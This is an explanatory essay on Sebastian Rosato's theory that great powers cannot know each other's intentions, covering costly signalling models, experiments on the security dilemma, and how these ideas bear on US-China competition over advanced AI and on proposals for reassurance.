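# Rosato on the unknowable intentions of great powers, and trust in the AI race

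## Why Rosato thinks great powers cannot know each other's intentions

Intentions pessimism is a theory in international relations about why powerful states distrust one another. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, developed it. His central claim, in the book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), is that a great power can "rarely if ever be confident" that other great powers mean it no harm. Without that confidence, great powers compete for arms and allies, and sometimes go to war.

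A great power is a state strong enough to put up a serious fight against the strongest state in the system. Great powers live in anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. The think tank Defense Priorities (2024) draws the usual conclusion that states must be able to defend themselves, because none can safely rely on the goodwill of others alone. But Hutto (2022) explains in *Ten Propositions Regarding Great Power Politics* that a great power that gathers influence, resources and territory for its own safety threatens the safety of other states. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. For example, a navy that one government builds to guard its shipping could also blockade its neighbour, and the neighbour has to plan for that.

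John Mearsheimer built the theory of offensive realism on these ideas in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). The theory has five assumptions: the international system is anarchic; every great power has some offensive military capability; no state can be sure that others will not use that capability against it; survival is each state's primary goal; and states plan rationally for survival. Mearsheimer argues that under these conditions great powers constantly seek more power and find cooperation hard, even if all of them want only to be safe.

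Much of the realist argument depends on the assumption about uncertainty. If a government could be sure that its neighbour's plans were peaceful, it would have little reason to fear the neighbour's tanks. Yet in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, a review of the book, Irfan (2023) points out that realists mostly treat uncertainty as an axiom. Rosato gives reasons for the uncertainty that Mearsheimer assumes. He first made the argument in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (*International Security*, Winter 2014/15). He condensed it in a May 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, and then expanded it into the book.

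### What counts as an intention

Rosato uses "intentions" to mean a state's plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He distinguishes current intentions, the plan a state has now, from future intentions, the plans it will have after it rethinks the current one.

Intentions differ from capabilities, which are what a state is able to do, and from goals, which are what it wants. A state that wants only security may plan to get it peacefully or, as Rosato notes in the Belfer Center brief, by eliminating its rivals. So even if American analysts proved that China's leaders wanted only security, they would not know whether those leaders planned to attack.

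Not everyone accepts so wide a gap between goals and plans. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who works on trust between states, gave a 1997 article the subtitle "Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other". Two security-seeking states have little reason to attack if they can recognise each other as such, but fear may be reason enough if they cannot. Rosato's argument is about whether they can.

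### Only a few people know the plan

Rosato argues that intentions are private information. Even in an open democracy such as the United States, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival. They want to keep those plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if pressed.

Rosato's opponents, whom he calls intentions optimists, reply that governments do sometimes get firsthand access to a rival's plans. In *Against Optimism*, the chapter of his book that answers them, Rosato argues that they greatly exaggerate the odds of this. A good counterexample to his view came the year after the book was published. In February 2022 President Joe Biden said he was "convinced" that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade Ukraine, and Russia did invade. American and British spies appear to have learned Putin's intentions even though he was an isolated autocrat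 with a small circle of advisers. War on the Rocks' *Can Intelligence Tell How Far Putin Will Go?* (2022) likened this achievement to the Holy Grail of intelligence work.

So the secrecy is not absolute. But the spies found a plan to attack in the near future. It is harder to be confident that a rival has no such plan and will not form one for years, which is what Rosato's claim is about. A single intercepted order can prove hostility, but an intelligence service that finds no plan cannot tell whether none exists or whether it looked in the wrong place.

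Irfan raises a more philosophical difficulty. Philosophers and psychologists developed the concept of intention for individual minds, and a state has no mind. Rosato mentions that some realists treat a circle of top leaders as the decision-makers, but Irfan asks whether and how the intentions of several people add up to the intention of a state. One possible answer is that the state's intention is whatever plan its leaders have agreed on. But staff officers have to draft such a plan and ministries have to fund it, so more people can leak it. A plan that stays in one leader's head is safer from spies, but it is less clearly the state's plan. Irfan grants that the difficulty affects a whole family of theories, not only Rosato's. It also doesn't help the optimists, because a government that cannot say whose intentions it should be reading is hardly in a better position to trust them.

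### Clues that fit peaceful and hostile plans alike

Many experts concede that outsiders cannot see a rival's plans directly and look for indirect evidence instead. Rosato considers this evidence unreliable in a specific sense: it is consistent with both benign and malign intent. The standard rule for updating beliefs, Bayes' rule, makes the point exact:

odds that the rival is benign, after a clue = odds before × (chance that a benign state produces the clue ÷ chance that a hostile state produces it)

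If both kinds of state would behave the same way, the fraction is one and an observer learns nothing from the clue. Rosato argues, in effect, that the fraction stays close to one for every clue great powers actually have.

Optimists treat a rival state's goals as one clue to its intentions, because states that seek security tend to be peaceful and states that seek hegemony, or dominance, tend to be aggressive. Rosato answers in the Belfer Center brief that goals are hard to establish even in retrospect. Scholars who have the documents still dispute whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony in Europe.

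Another school expects states with the same ideology to trust each other. Rosato cites the First World War as a counterexample, since Germany fought four other liberal great powers: Britain, France, Italy and the United States. This works only if Imperial Germany counts as liberal, which is contestable because the Kaiser, not the parliament, chose the chancellor. Rosato also argues, independently of this example, that nationalism has been the most powerful ideology of the modern period, and that nationalist states expect each other to pursue their own interests, by force if that suits them.

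Democracy is the most popular clue to a state's intentions. The usual reasoning is that voters and antiwar groups restrain elected leaders. Rosato responds that leaders use their privileged information, reputation for expertise and authority over security policy to get the policies they want, and that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. His response doesn't rule out the narrower claim made by most defenders of the "democratic peace", that democracies rarely fight one another. But that claim gives little reassurance in the case Rosato cares about most, because China is not a democracy.

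Other clues come from behaviour. A state could show that it means no harm by cutting its arsenal deeply. Rosato thinks great powers will seldom do so, because the cuts might leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. He finds few historical examples. A state could instead buy mainly defensive weapons, but governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive, and a great power with many missions needs a mix of weapons.

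Rosato also thinks observers can learn little about a state's intentions from its membership of international institutions. He argues that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations required no explicit renunciation of force and allowed no penalties against rule breakers, and that powerful states break their commitments when they choose. The claim about renouncing force is too strong for the United Nations, since Article 2(4) of its Charter commits members to refrain from the threat or use of force. The claim about penalties is more accurate, at least for the five permanent members of the Security Council, who can veto any measure against themselves.

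Rosato allows that a state's past conduct is a guide to its present plans if the same leader has the same goals in the same domestic and international circumstances. These conditions seldom all hold at once for long.

The strongest objection to this catalogue is that it takes the clues one at a time. Even if each is only slightly informative, several together might be a dependable guide. *Against Optimism* lists this among the arguments that Rosato rejects as logically and empirically flawed. The argument has some force if the clues are independent of each other. Suppose a government thinks a rival is as likely to be benign as hostile, and sees a clue that a benign state is one and a half times as likely to produce. Its confidence that the rival is benign rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and five such independent clues raise it to about 88 per cent. But a hostile state that wants to look peaceful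 will join the institution, make the speech and delay the missile programme all at once, so five clues may be little more informative than one.

### Reasons to mislead

Rosato next argues that states do have such motives. An aggressor gains by appearing peaceful because its victims will relax. To deter an attack, a peaceful state may also hide its plans or even appear more aggressive than it is. Rosato adds that all states follow the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to conceal their capacities and plans until they are ready to act. Every great power knows that the others have these incentives, so it discounts what it sees.

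The standard objection is that some actions require sacrifices a hostile state would not make just to appear benign. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) explains the reasoning in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. An action that requires no sacrifice carries no credible information, because either a benign or a hostile state could take it. A costly signal uses up resources that the state cannot recover, or severely limits what it can do later, and a hostile state would be unwilling to accept that. Yarhi-Milo draws here on Kydd's work, and on Charles Glaser's for the related idea that a large change in armaments reveals a state's intentions.

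Glaser and Kydd both criticized Rosato's article in *International Security*. Their responses appear in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), along with responses from Mark Haas and John Owen and a contribution from Rosato. Rosato argues about costly signals, as he does about arms cuts, that a concession big enough to be convincing is also big enough to be dangerous, so great powers rarely make one. He concludes that observable evidence reduces uncertainty only marginally, at best. His argument depends more on how rare such concessions are than on logic. It would fail if states could find concessions that a hostile rival would refuse to make but a benign one could safely make, a possibility Kydd explores in his model of reassurance.

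How leaders interpret signals also matters. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the United States judged the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. The evidence fitted a theory Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention better than it fitted the theories that observers rely on costly behaviour or on military capabilities. Leaders give weight to vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and interpret it through what they already believe. A hawk may dismiss even a costly concession as a trick or a sign of economic trouble. Intelligence services favour information they are organised to count, usually about weapons.

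Yarhi-Milo's findings only partly support Rosato. They show that a sincere concession can fail to reassure, but they also suggest that leaders can become confident about a rival on thin evidence, such as a few good meetings. Those leaders might be wrong, and Yarhi-Milo does not try to determine whether their judgements were correct. But whether states compete depends on what their leaders believe, and leaders can trust a rival even if Rosato is right that they lack good grounds to.

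### Plans change

Rosato thinks the larger problem would remain even if a government overcame all of this and learned exactly what its rival planned today. The rival could later change its plans, and spying cannot reveal decisions that nobody has made yet. New leaders come to power with new ideas, and existing ones change their minds. Shifts in the balance of power, new technologies and new alliances also give a state reason to revise its plans.

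Optimists answer that present intentions are evidence about future ones. Rosato considers indirect evidence about the future the least reliable of all. That is hard to dispute over a span of thirty years, and his theory is strongest here because better intelligence would not help. But the premise applies to a state's closest allies as much as to its rivals, and governments do not arm equally against both. Much also depends on how far ahead governments need to see. A government that could spot a rival's change of course and rearm in time has less need to know what the rival will want decades from now.

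### Five friendships under examination

Rosato tests the theory on five relationships that optimists regard as cases of mutual trust: Bismarck's Germany and Russia (1871 to 1890), Britain and the United States during the "great rapprochement" (1895 to 1906), France and Germany after the First World War (1919 to 1930), the United States and Japan in the same period, and the United States and the Soviet Union as the Cold War was ending (1985 to 1990). These cases are well chosen, because mistrust between obvious enemies would prove little. Rosato finds that in all five, the two sides were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result.

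The end of the Cold War is perhaps the most demanding of the five cases, because Mikhail Gorbachev's government made concessions that ought to count as costly signals. Rosato traces them in the chapter *The End of the Cold War*. The Soviet Union began with unilateral arms control initiatives, such as a halt to nuclear testing from August 1985 until 1987. Gorbachev then sought a "grand compromise" at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, offering deep cuts in nuclear arsenals if the United States would confine its work on missile defence to the laboratory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many of them as the United States did. A year later Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and by February 1989 the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

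For each of these episodes, Rosato uses the historical record to examine how American and Soviet decision-makers viewed each other's intentions. He finds that they remained acutely uncertain throughout, and that neither side came close to trusting the other. The competition did become one-sided in the last two years, but Rosato argues that this was because the Soviet Union could no longer afford it, while the United States carried on.

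Some of the evidence points the other way. When a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan in May 1988 about having called the Soviet Union an evil empire, he replied that he had been talking about another time, another era. This doesn't show that he was confident about Soviet plans, and other American officials had doubts. But it raises the question of how much certainty "confident" requires. If one worried official is enough to show mistrust, no two states will ever count as trusting each other, and the theory will be true but uninformative. The late 1980s look more favourable to the optimists if a government only has to think peace is very likely.

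Irfan also argues that great powers should by definition have the means to compete for security. In a world of only two superpowers, a state that stops competing with its main adversary has arguably ceased to be a great power, so its behaviour is little evidence of how great powers behave. Britain around 1900 also gave up competing with the United States for lack of resources, but Irfan distinguishes that case because Britain faced other adversaries in other regions and the Americans were far away. The criticism applies mainly to the last two years of the period, since Rosato finds both sides still competing before then. But if poverty explains why Moscow stopped competing, its restraint is not evidence of either trust or distrust, and Rosato's case for those years has to depend on what officials said and wrote.

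### The forecast for the United States and China

Rosato developed the argument before artificial intelligence became central to the rivalry between the United States and China, and his forecast concerns military and diplomatic positions in Asia. In a 2015 Belfer Center brief, he expects each side to build up its forces and alliances because it knows the other is strong but is uncertain of the other's intentions. Each build-up will alarm the other side and provoke a response, which could lead to arms races, crises and possibly war. Rosato saw this process already starting. The Obama administration kept asking China to clarify its intentions while moving forces and diplomatic effort towards Asia, and Chinese leaders voiced misgivings about American plans and grew more assertive. Rosato writes that "great power conflict is destiny" and that there is little either government could do or say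 to persuade the other of its peaceful intentions.

The book is more measured. In the chapter *On the United States and China*, Rosato applies the theory to the years from 2000 to 2020 and concludes that the United States had begun to compete with China because it was acutely uncertain about Chinese intentions. American leaders may instead have been convinced that those intentions were hostile. The 2017 US National Security Strategy called China a revisionist power, meaning one that wants to overturn the existing order, which is a firm judgment about its intentions. Both explanations predict an arms build-up, so the build-up alone can't show which is right.

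Scholars still have not settled what China wants. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan published "What Does China Want?" in *International Security*, and Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) replied in the same journal with "The Challenge of Studying What China Wants." Rosato predicts that American decision-makers will in all likelihood remain far from confident that China means well. If China completes its rise, he expects considerably more intense competition than in 2020 and a higher chance of war.

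## Whether uncertainty justifies assuming the worst

Even if Rosato is right that great powers can rarely if ever be confident about each other's intentions, it isn't obvious how they should respond. Arguments in this area often conflate three claims: that a state cannot be certain its rival is benign, that it cannot be confident of this, and that it should act as if the rival were hostile (the worst-case assumption).

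A state can lack certainty or confidence that its rival is benign without assuming the worst. Trust is the probability a state assigns to its rival being benign. A state that lacks certainty has trust below 1, and a state that lacks confidence has trust below some high level, perhaps 0.9. A state that assumes the worst acts as if its trust were 0. A government that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to be benign is neither certain nor confident, but it has not concluded that the rival is hostile.

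Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), found this gap in the branch of realism that descends from Kenneth Waltz and includes Mearsheimer. These realists think states respond to the mere possibility of conflict, because war can destroy a state, intentions are uncertain and can change, and only a state's own defences reliably protect it. Brooks replies that a rational state could accept all three reasons and still weigh probabilities, because military preparation takes money from the economy on which future strength depends. He concludes that the worst-case assumption comes from a view of human psychology as very fearful, rather than from anarchy.

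Brooks also names governments that accepted some military risk for the sake of their economies, such as Britain in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. These cases show that states don't always plan for the worst, though the British one is poor evidence that this is wise.

### How much trust a state needs

A simple game makes the missing premise visible. Two states each choose to cooperate, for instance by holding back on arms, or to defect, for instance by building them. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it alone defects, 0 if both defect, and −1 if it cooperates and its rival exploits it. Assume that a benign rival will cooperate and a hostile one will defect. If the state's trust is t, its expected payoffs are:

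cooperate: 2t − (1 − t) = 3t − 1

defect: t

Cooperation is better whenever t, the probability that the rival is benign, is above 1/2. A state that puts this probability at 60 per cent should therefore cooperate, even though it isn't confident that its rival is benign.

Now suppose that the state loses 19 instead of 1 if it is exploited, perhaps because its rival would use the advantage to conquer it. Cooperating then yields 21t − 19, and the threshold rises to 0.95, so even a state that is 90 per cent sure it can trust its rival should defect.

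Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, give the general formula for how likely the rival's cooperation must be:

threshold = w ÷ (w + b)

Here w is how much worse off a state is when its rival exploits it than when both defect, and b is how much better off it is when both cooperate than when it defects alone. In the first example, both are 1. In the second, w is 19 and b is still 1.

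So uncertainty justifies defection only if w is also very large compared with b. Mearsheimer supplies that premise by pointing out that war can mean mass killing and even the end of the state. But w measures only how much worse exploitation is than mutual competition, which can also end in war. If mutual defection is worth −15 in the second example instead of 0, then w is only 4 and the threshold falls to 0.8. Rosato himself expects competition to bring arms races, crises and possibly war, so he must count these dangers against defection as well as counting the danger of exploitation against cooperation.

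Requiring a high level of trust is also different from assuming the worst, because evidence still matters. A state that needs trust of 0.95 to cooperate and has 0.9 should change its policy if it learns something that raises its trust to 0.96, while a state that assumes the worst would ignore the news. Rosato can reach his conclusion without the worst-case assumption as long as trust stays below the threshold, which it will if the clues are as weak as he says and the stakes are as high as Mearsheimer says. He can also allow for responses that the game leaves out, between full cooperation and full defection, such as a moderate build-up as insurance.

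### When each side fears the other's fear

The calculation assumed that a benign rival will cooperate, but such a rival may be frightened too. If it cooperates only 70 per cent of the time, the trust needed in the first example rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. In the second example, even complete trust is not enough.

In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both states want only security, but neither knows exactly whether current military technology favours attack or defence. If it favours attack, each would rather exploit the other than cooperate. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the technology. A high reading indicates that defence has the advantage.

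If states cooperate at all, there must be a lowest reading at which they do. In the simplest versions of the model, a state with that reading thinks there is an even chance that its rival's reading is lower, in which case the rival will defect. If w is larger than b, the state needs a better than even chance that its rival will cooperate, so it defects too. The same reasoning rules out every other candidate for the lowest cooperative reading, so the two states never cooperate, even when each is certain that defence has the advantage and certain that the other is certain of it.

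Talking often doesn't help the two states, because a state that intends to defect still wants the other to cooperate and will say whatever encourages that. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) calls this kind of problem "misunderstanding", which is doubt about what the other side believes. It distinguishes this from "mistrust", which is doubt about the other side's preferences or capabilities.

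This is the best rational argument for realist pessimism, and it makes no worst-case assumption. But it depends on w being larger than b. Acharya and Ramsay find that cooperation is possible when w is 4 and b is 8, for example. They also let states communicate only through statements that require no sacrifice, and they suspect that signals requiring a sacrifice would often work.

### Kydd's answer: start with something smaller

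In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd built a theory of such signals. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the model further in a 2005 book, and Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) sets out a version with the payoffs used above.

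The states play two rounds. Unlike a benign state, a hostile state gets more from exploiting a cooperative rival (2) than from mutual cooperation (1). Each state knows its own type but not the other's. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a number that sets the stakes. Kydd suggests that the first round could be a trade treaty and the second a security treaty. After the first round, each state sees what the other did, revises its trust, and chooses again.

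In this example, two states' trust is only 1/3, too low for cooperation in a single round. Everyone expects benign states to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones to defect, and afterwards treats any state that defected as hostile. The table shows what each type can expect over both rounds.

| First-round stakes (second round = 1) | Benign state cooperates first | Benign state defects first | Hostile state cooperates first | Hostile state defects first |
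|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the first-round stakes are 0.2, a hostile state does better by pretending to be benign, because it gives up little now and can exploit its rival later, when more is at stake. Its cooperation therefore reveals nothing. When the stakes are 3, a benign state finds cooperation too risky. In between, benign states cooperate and hostile ones take the immediate gain, so each state learns from the first round whether the other is benign or hostile. Two benign states can then cooperate fully in the second round.

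Kydd argues that such a middle range always exists. Hostile and benign states lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only a hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating, so a benign state is always somewhat more willing to risk it. He concludes that benign states can reach cooperation "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

However, the range narrows as trust falls. With these payoffs and trust below 1/2, it runs from 2t to 2t ÷ (1 − 2t). At a trust of 1/3, the range is 0.67 to 2, which leaves plenty of room for error. At a trust of 0.1, it is only 0.2 to 0.25, so two very suspicious governments would have to judge the stakes very precisely, and agree about them, to read each other's behaviour correctly.

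The model also holds each state's type fixed between rounds, so it does not rebut Rosato's point that plans change. A defender of Kydd could say that a type is a lasting preference and changes more slowly than a plan. That seems reasonable over a few years, but less so over the decades it takes a rising power to overtake its rival.

### Signals too cheap or too dangerous

Realists doubt that governments often find a first round with suitable stakes. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem" and trace it to Rosato, among others. Rosato's point that a convincing concession is also dangerous applies to insecure states. If exploitation is difficult or unlikely, a cooperative gesture is safe, but a hostile government can safely make it too.

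Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, applies the objection to military forces. He argues that reassurance is difficult even when defensive weapons are distinguishable from offensive ones and also more effective, because every state, including a hostile one, then has reason to buy them. A benign state therefore has to make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery finds that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if the two kinds of weapon are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies.

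The most recent version, Yoder's (2026) *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, adds the problem of shifting power. A rising state with hostile aims has a strong reason to behave well while it is weak, since bad behaviour would lead stronger states to hold it back. In Kydd's terms, its second round is worth far more than its first, which puts it in the top row of the table. Yoder thinks this helps explain why American observers found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with American-led institutions, as a hostile China also would have done.

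Uncooperative behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. China might want to control the South China Sea for its natural resources, regional military power, command of trade routes or national identity. The United States has much more to fear from some of these motives than from others, and China has an incentive to claim the harmless ones.

Yoder nevertheless rejects the view that reassurance is effectively impossible. A declining state can adopt a limited policy of containment and keep it up whatever the rising state does. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be benign, since it will meet some opposition anyway, and a rising state's cooperation becomes somewhat better evidence of its intentions. The declining state could also withdraw from a region and see how the rising state behaves with fewer constraints. But containment would also restrict a benign rival, and withdrawal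 may hand a region to a hostile one.

Kydd's model shows that benign states can identify each other under some conditions, but we can't tell from it how often real disputes offer stakes in the right range, or whether people would use such disputes.

### Students in the security dilemma

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave as the model predicts. They recruited 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. First-round stakes took six values, from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and nothing if exploited. Between the rounds, players guessed the other's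 type and stated how sure they were, earning 50 cents if the guess was right.

Kydd's mechanism did appear, in that hostile players cooperated less as the first-round stakes rose, which made cooperation better evidence of benign intentions. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players' trust also rose more after a costlier signal. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

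But benign pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, they should always have cooperated in the second round. With all levels of trust pooled, the actual rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, and when trust was high it peaked at 54 per cent. When trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs ended in conflict even at medium stakes. Kydd's claim that initial mistrust is no obstacle did not hold up. These rates count pairs, though, and one cautious player is enough to stop a pair from cooperating. If partners had chosen independently, a pair rate of 54 per cent would mean that about 73 per cent of individual players cooperated.

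Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is irrational but common. Where cooperation was the better choice, given how the other subjects played, benign players still defected in the first round 43.4 per cent of the time. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, for instance, cooperating was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. Defectors guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for cooperators. If so, offensive realism fails as a theory of what anarchy compels rational states to do, but it may still describe how some leaders think.

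"Worst-case" is too strong a term for what these players did. When the other player cooperated, the defectors' trust still rose by 0.189, compared with 0.254 for cooperators. The defectors were pessimists who learned too little from the other player's cooperation, which is different from assuming that the other player was hostile. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that some defectors may have disliked risk.

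Other evidence suggests that this pessimism also appears outside games played for money. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to revise their beliefs after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal drove opinions further apart. That fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that officials interpret a rival's behaviour in light of what they already believe.

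Yoder and Haynes argue that experienced policymakers are probably more rational than their student subjects, if they differ at all. In that case, the evidence that Kydd's mechanism works would carry over to governments, but the low rates of cooperation might not. Leaders also deal with the same rival for years and have advisers to correct them, whereas the students faced a new random partner in each game. But the students knew the exact probability that their partner was benign, and leaders don't know that probability for their rivals.

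The larger difference is in the stakes. The experiment used payoffs for which w and b are equal, so a trust of 1/2 was enough for cooperation in a single round, and a wrong choice in the second round cost a benign player about 33 cents. A student who defected at a trust of 2/3 was usually giving up money, but a president with the same trust would be right to defect if they believed that exploitation would be nineteen times as bad as in the basic game.

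## What the argument implies for the United States and China as AI rivals

Rosato's theory is about armies, alliances and treaties. Writers on AI rivalry have made similar arguments using other sources. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite neither Rosato nor Mearsheimer and draw on research into how states make credible commitments. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite Waltz and Robert Jervis and work from defensive realism, the view that states mainly want security. Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, comes closer to Rosato's school by applying offensive realism to AI and global hegemony. Applying Rosato's argument to AI therefore means combining his claim about intentions with claims about AI that he did not make.

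### The case for racing

The reconstruction is most persuasive if advanced AI could give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Most authors have in mind artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument then goes like this:

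1. As Rosato argues, great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their rivals have benign intentions.
2. The first state to build ASI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A state that holds back while a hostile rival builds ASI could therefore lose its independence for good.
4. So a state should hold back only if it is very confident that its rival won't take advantage of this.
5. It can't be that confident, so it should race, and its rival should do the same.

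Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them." They think, for example, that American promises to use ASI peacefully would not reassure Russia. They expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and instead of advocating a race, they want to build a system of deterrence on those threats.

One of the better answers to Rosato is that a state can rearm once it sees a rival change course. The third step removes that answer, because the state may never get the chance to rearm if ASI gives its rival a lasting advantage.

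The second step is the most doubtful. Katzke and Futerman think it requires ASI to bring a very fast jump in military power, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. ASI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully automated AI research could produce such a jump and turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Patell and Guest are less sure, because the leading state would have to meet many demanding technical conditions to escape unacceptable retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also reports James Fearon's view that even ASI would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to nuclear powers. But a government can fear that its rival will get a decisive advantage without being convinced that one is possible.

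### Why AI makes reassurance harder

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure its rivals. The worst thing those rivals might fear is what they call "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. A strategy of "restraint" means showing that the United States would not trample them even if it easily could. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles.

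One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's restraint today is poor evidence of how it will behave after a huge gain in power. Other countries can now punish the United States by retaliating, leaving alliances or refusing to trade. With a decisive advantage, it would have much less reason to care. Even a large financial penalty might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

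Their formal model shows how much this weakens costly signals. State A is on course for a decisive advantage and is either restrained or aggressive. State B observes A's signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. Suppose each side would lose 10 in the war, and an aggressive A would gain 50 by dominating B. Suppose also that B will attack unless A first accepts some loss to show restraint. A restrained A will accept a loss of up to 10, because any smaller loss is better than war. An aggressive A will accept a loss of up to 60, because it avoids the war and also gets to dominate B. The numbers are only illustrative, but as long as dominance brings any gain, an aggressive state will accept any loss that a restrained one would. This undermines Kydd's mechanism, which depends on benign states being more willing than hostile ones to take risks for cooperation.

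Some costly signals do not impose their cost up front. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, apply four kinds of costly signal to AI policy. Their examples concern AI policy in general, rather than the situation Patell and Guest's objections address, in which a state may be about to gain a decisive advantage.

| Kind of signal | Example from CSET | Patell and Guest's objection |
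|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a price for breaking a promise | Public commitments to test AI models | A dominant state may no longer fear for its reputation |
| Sunk costs: a price paid now, whatever happens | Facilities for testing and evaluation | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment costs: a price paid later, whatever happens | Tools to account for AI chips in data centres | An aggressive state would pay it too |
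| Reducible costs: a price paid now that good conduct can win back | Investment in more interpretable AI models | The price may be too small beside the gains from dominance |

Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they can change what an aggressive state wants to do, even if they don't reveal that it is aggressive. In the example, a penalty of more than 50 for trampling would deter an aggressive state. But it is hard to find a penalty that large that would still matter to a state with a decisive advantage.

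The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that a state's leaders and aims can change. This is Rosato's premise about future intentions in the language of game theory. Patell and Guest calculate how much it matters. Suppose B is convinced that A is restrained today but thinks A might turn aggressive by the time it has the advantage. If that aggression would be ten times as bad for B as a preventive war, B does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of A changing is above 10 per cent. The chance could easily exceed 10 per cent for the United States, which holds a presidential election every four years.

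ASI could also change a state's intentions. Rosato lists new technologies and shifts in the balance of power among the reasons states revise their plans, and ASI would bring both. Patell and Guest add that leaders may start to want dominance as it becomes achievable. No government has ever held that much power, so a rival has no past example to reassure it about how such a government would behave.

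### Why restraint might still work

Patell and Guest still think restraint is more feasible than these problems suggest, because a real rival would be unsure about much more than American intentions. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is close to one. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 25 per cent chance that the United States would then trample China. The combined risk is 3 per cent, well below the 10 per cent at which preventive war became the better choice in the earlier example. If China were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the risk would be 25 per cent.

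Uncertainty therefore has a calming effect that Rosato's argument leaves out. A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case it needs reassurance for only a few years. But the calculation is about war, and racing is much less drastic. A government that wouldn't start a war over a 3 per cent risk might still build many data centres because of it.

Among other measures, Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want an AI system to behave. A system that followed this rule would refuse to help a military planner violate another country's sovereignty. However, training doesn't reliably make AI systems follow their specifications, and anyone with access to a model can cheaply retrain it. The United States could also build another model without the rule. Making the rule permanent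 would create a new danger, because developers need to be able to correct an AI system's goals if they turn out to be wrong.

They also suggest a kind of escrow, in which the United States would house a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. This is a more tangible penalty than a damaged reputation, but it is hard to decide how many chips to send, because too few would not deter an aggressive government and too many would be politically impossible. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on another country. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington seems very unlikely to accept this today, and that it isn't obvious that it should.

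Rendall and colleagues make the more modest proposal that states share research on how to keep AI under control. No state wants its rival to lose control of ASI, and the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think sharing would also signal cooperative intentions. The signal is probably weak, because a hostile state would also gain from making its rival's systems safer. But sharing could make an accident less likely whatever either government intends, so it's worth doing even if it reassures nobody.

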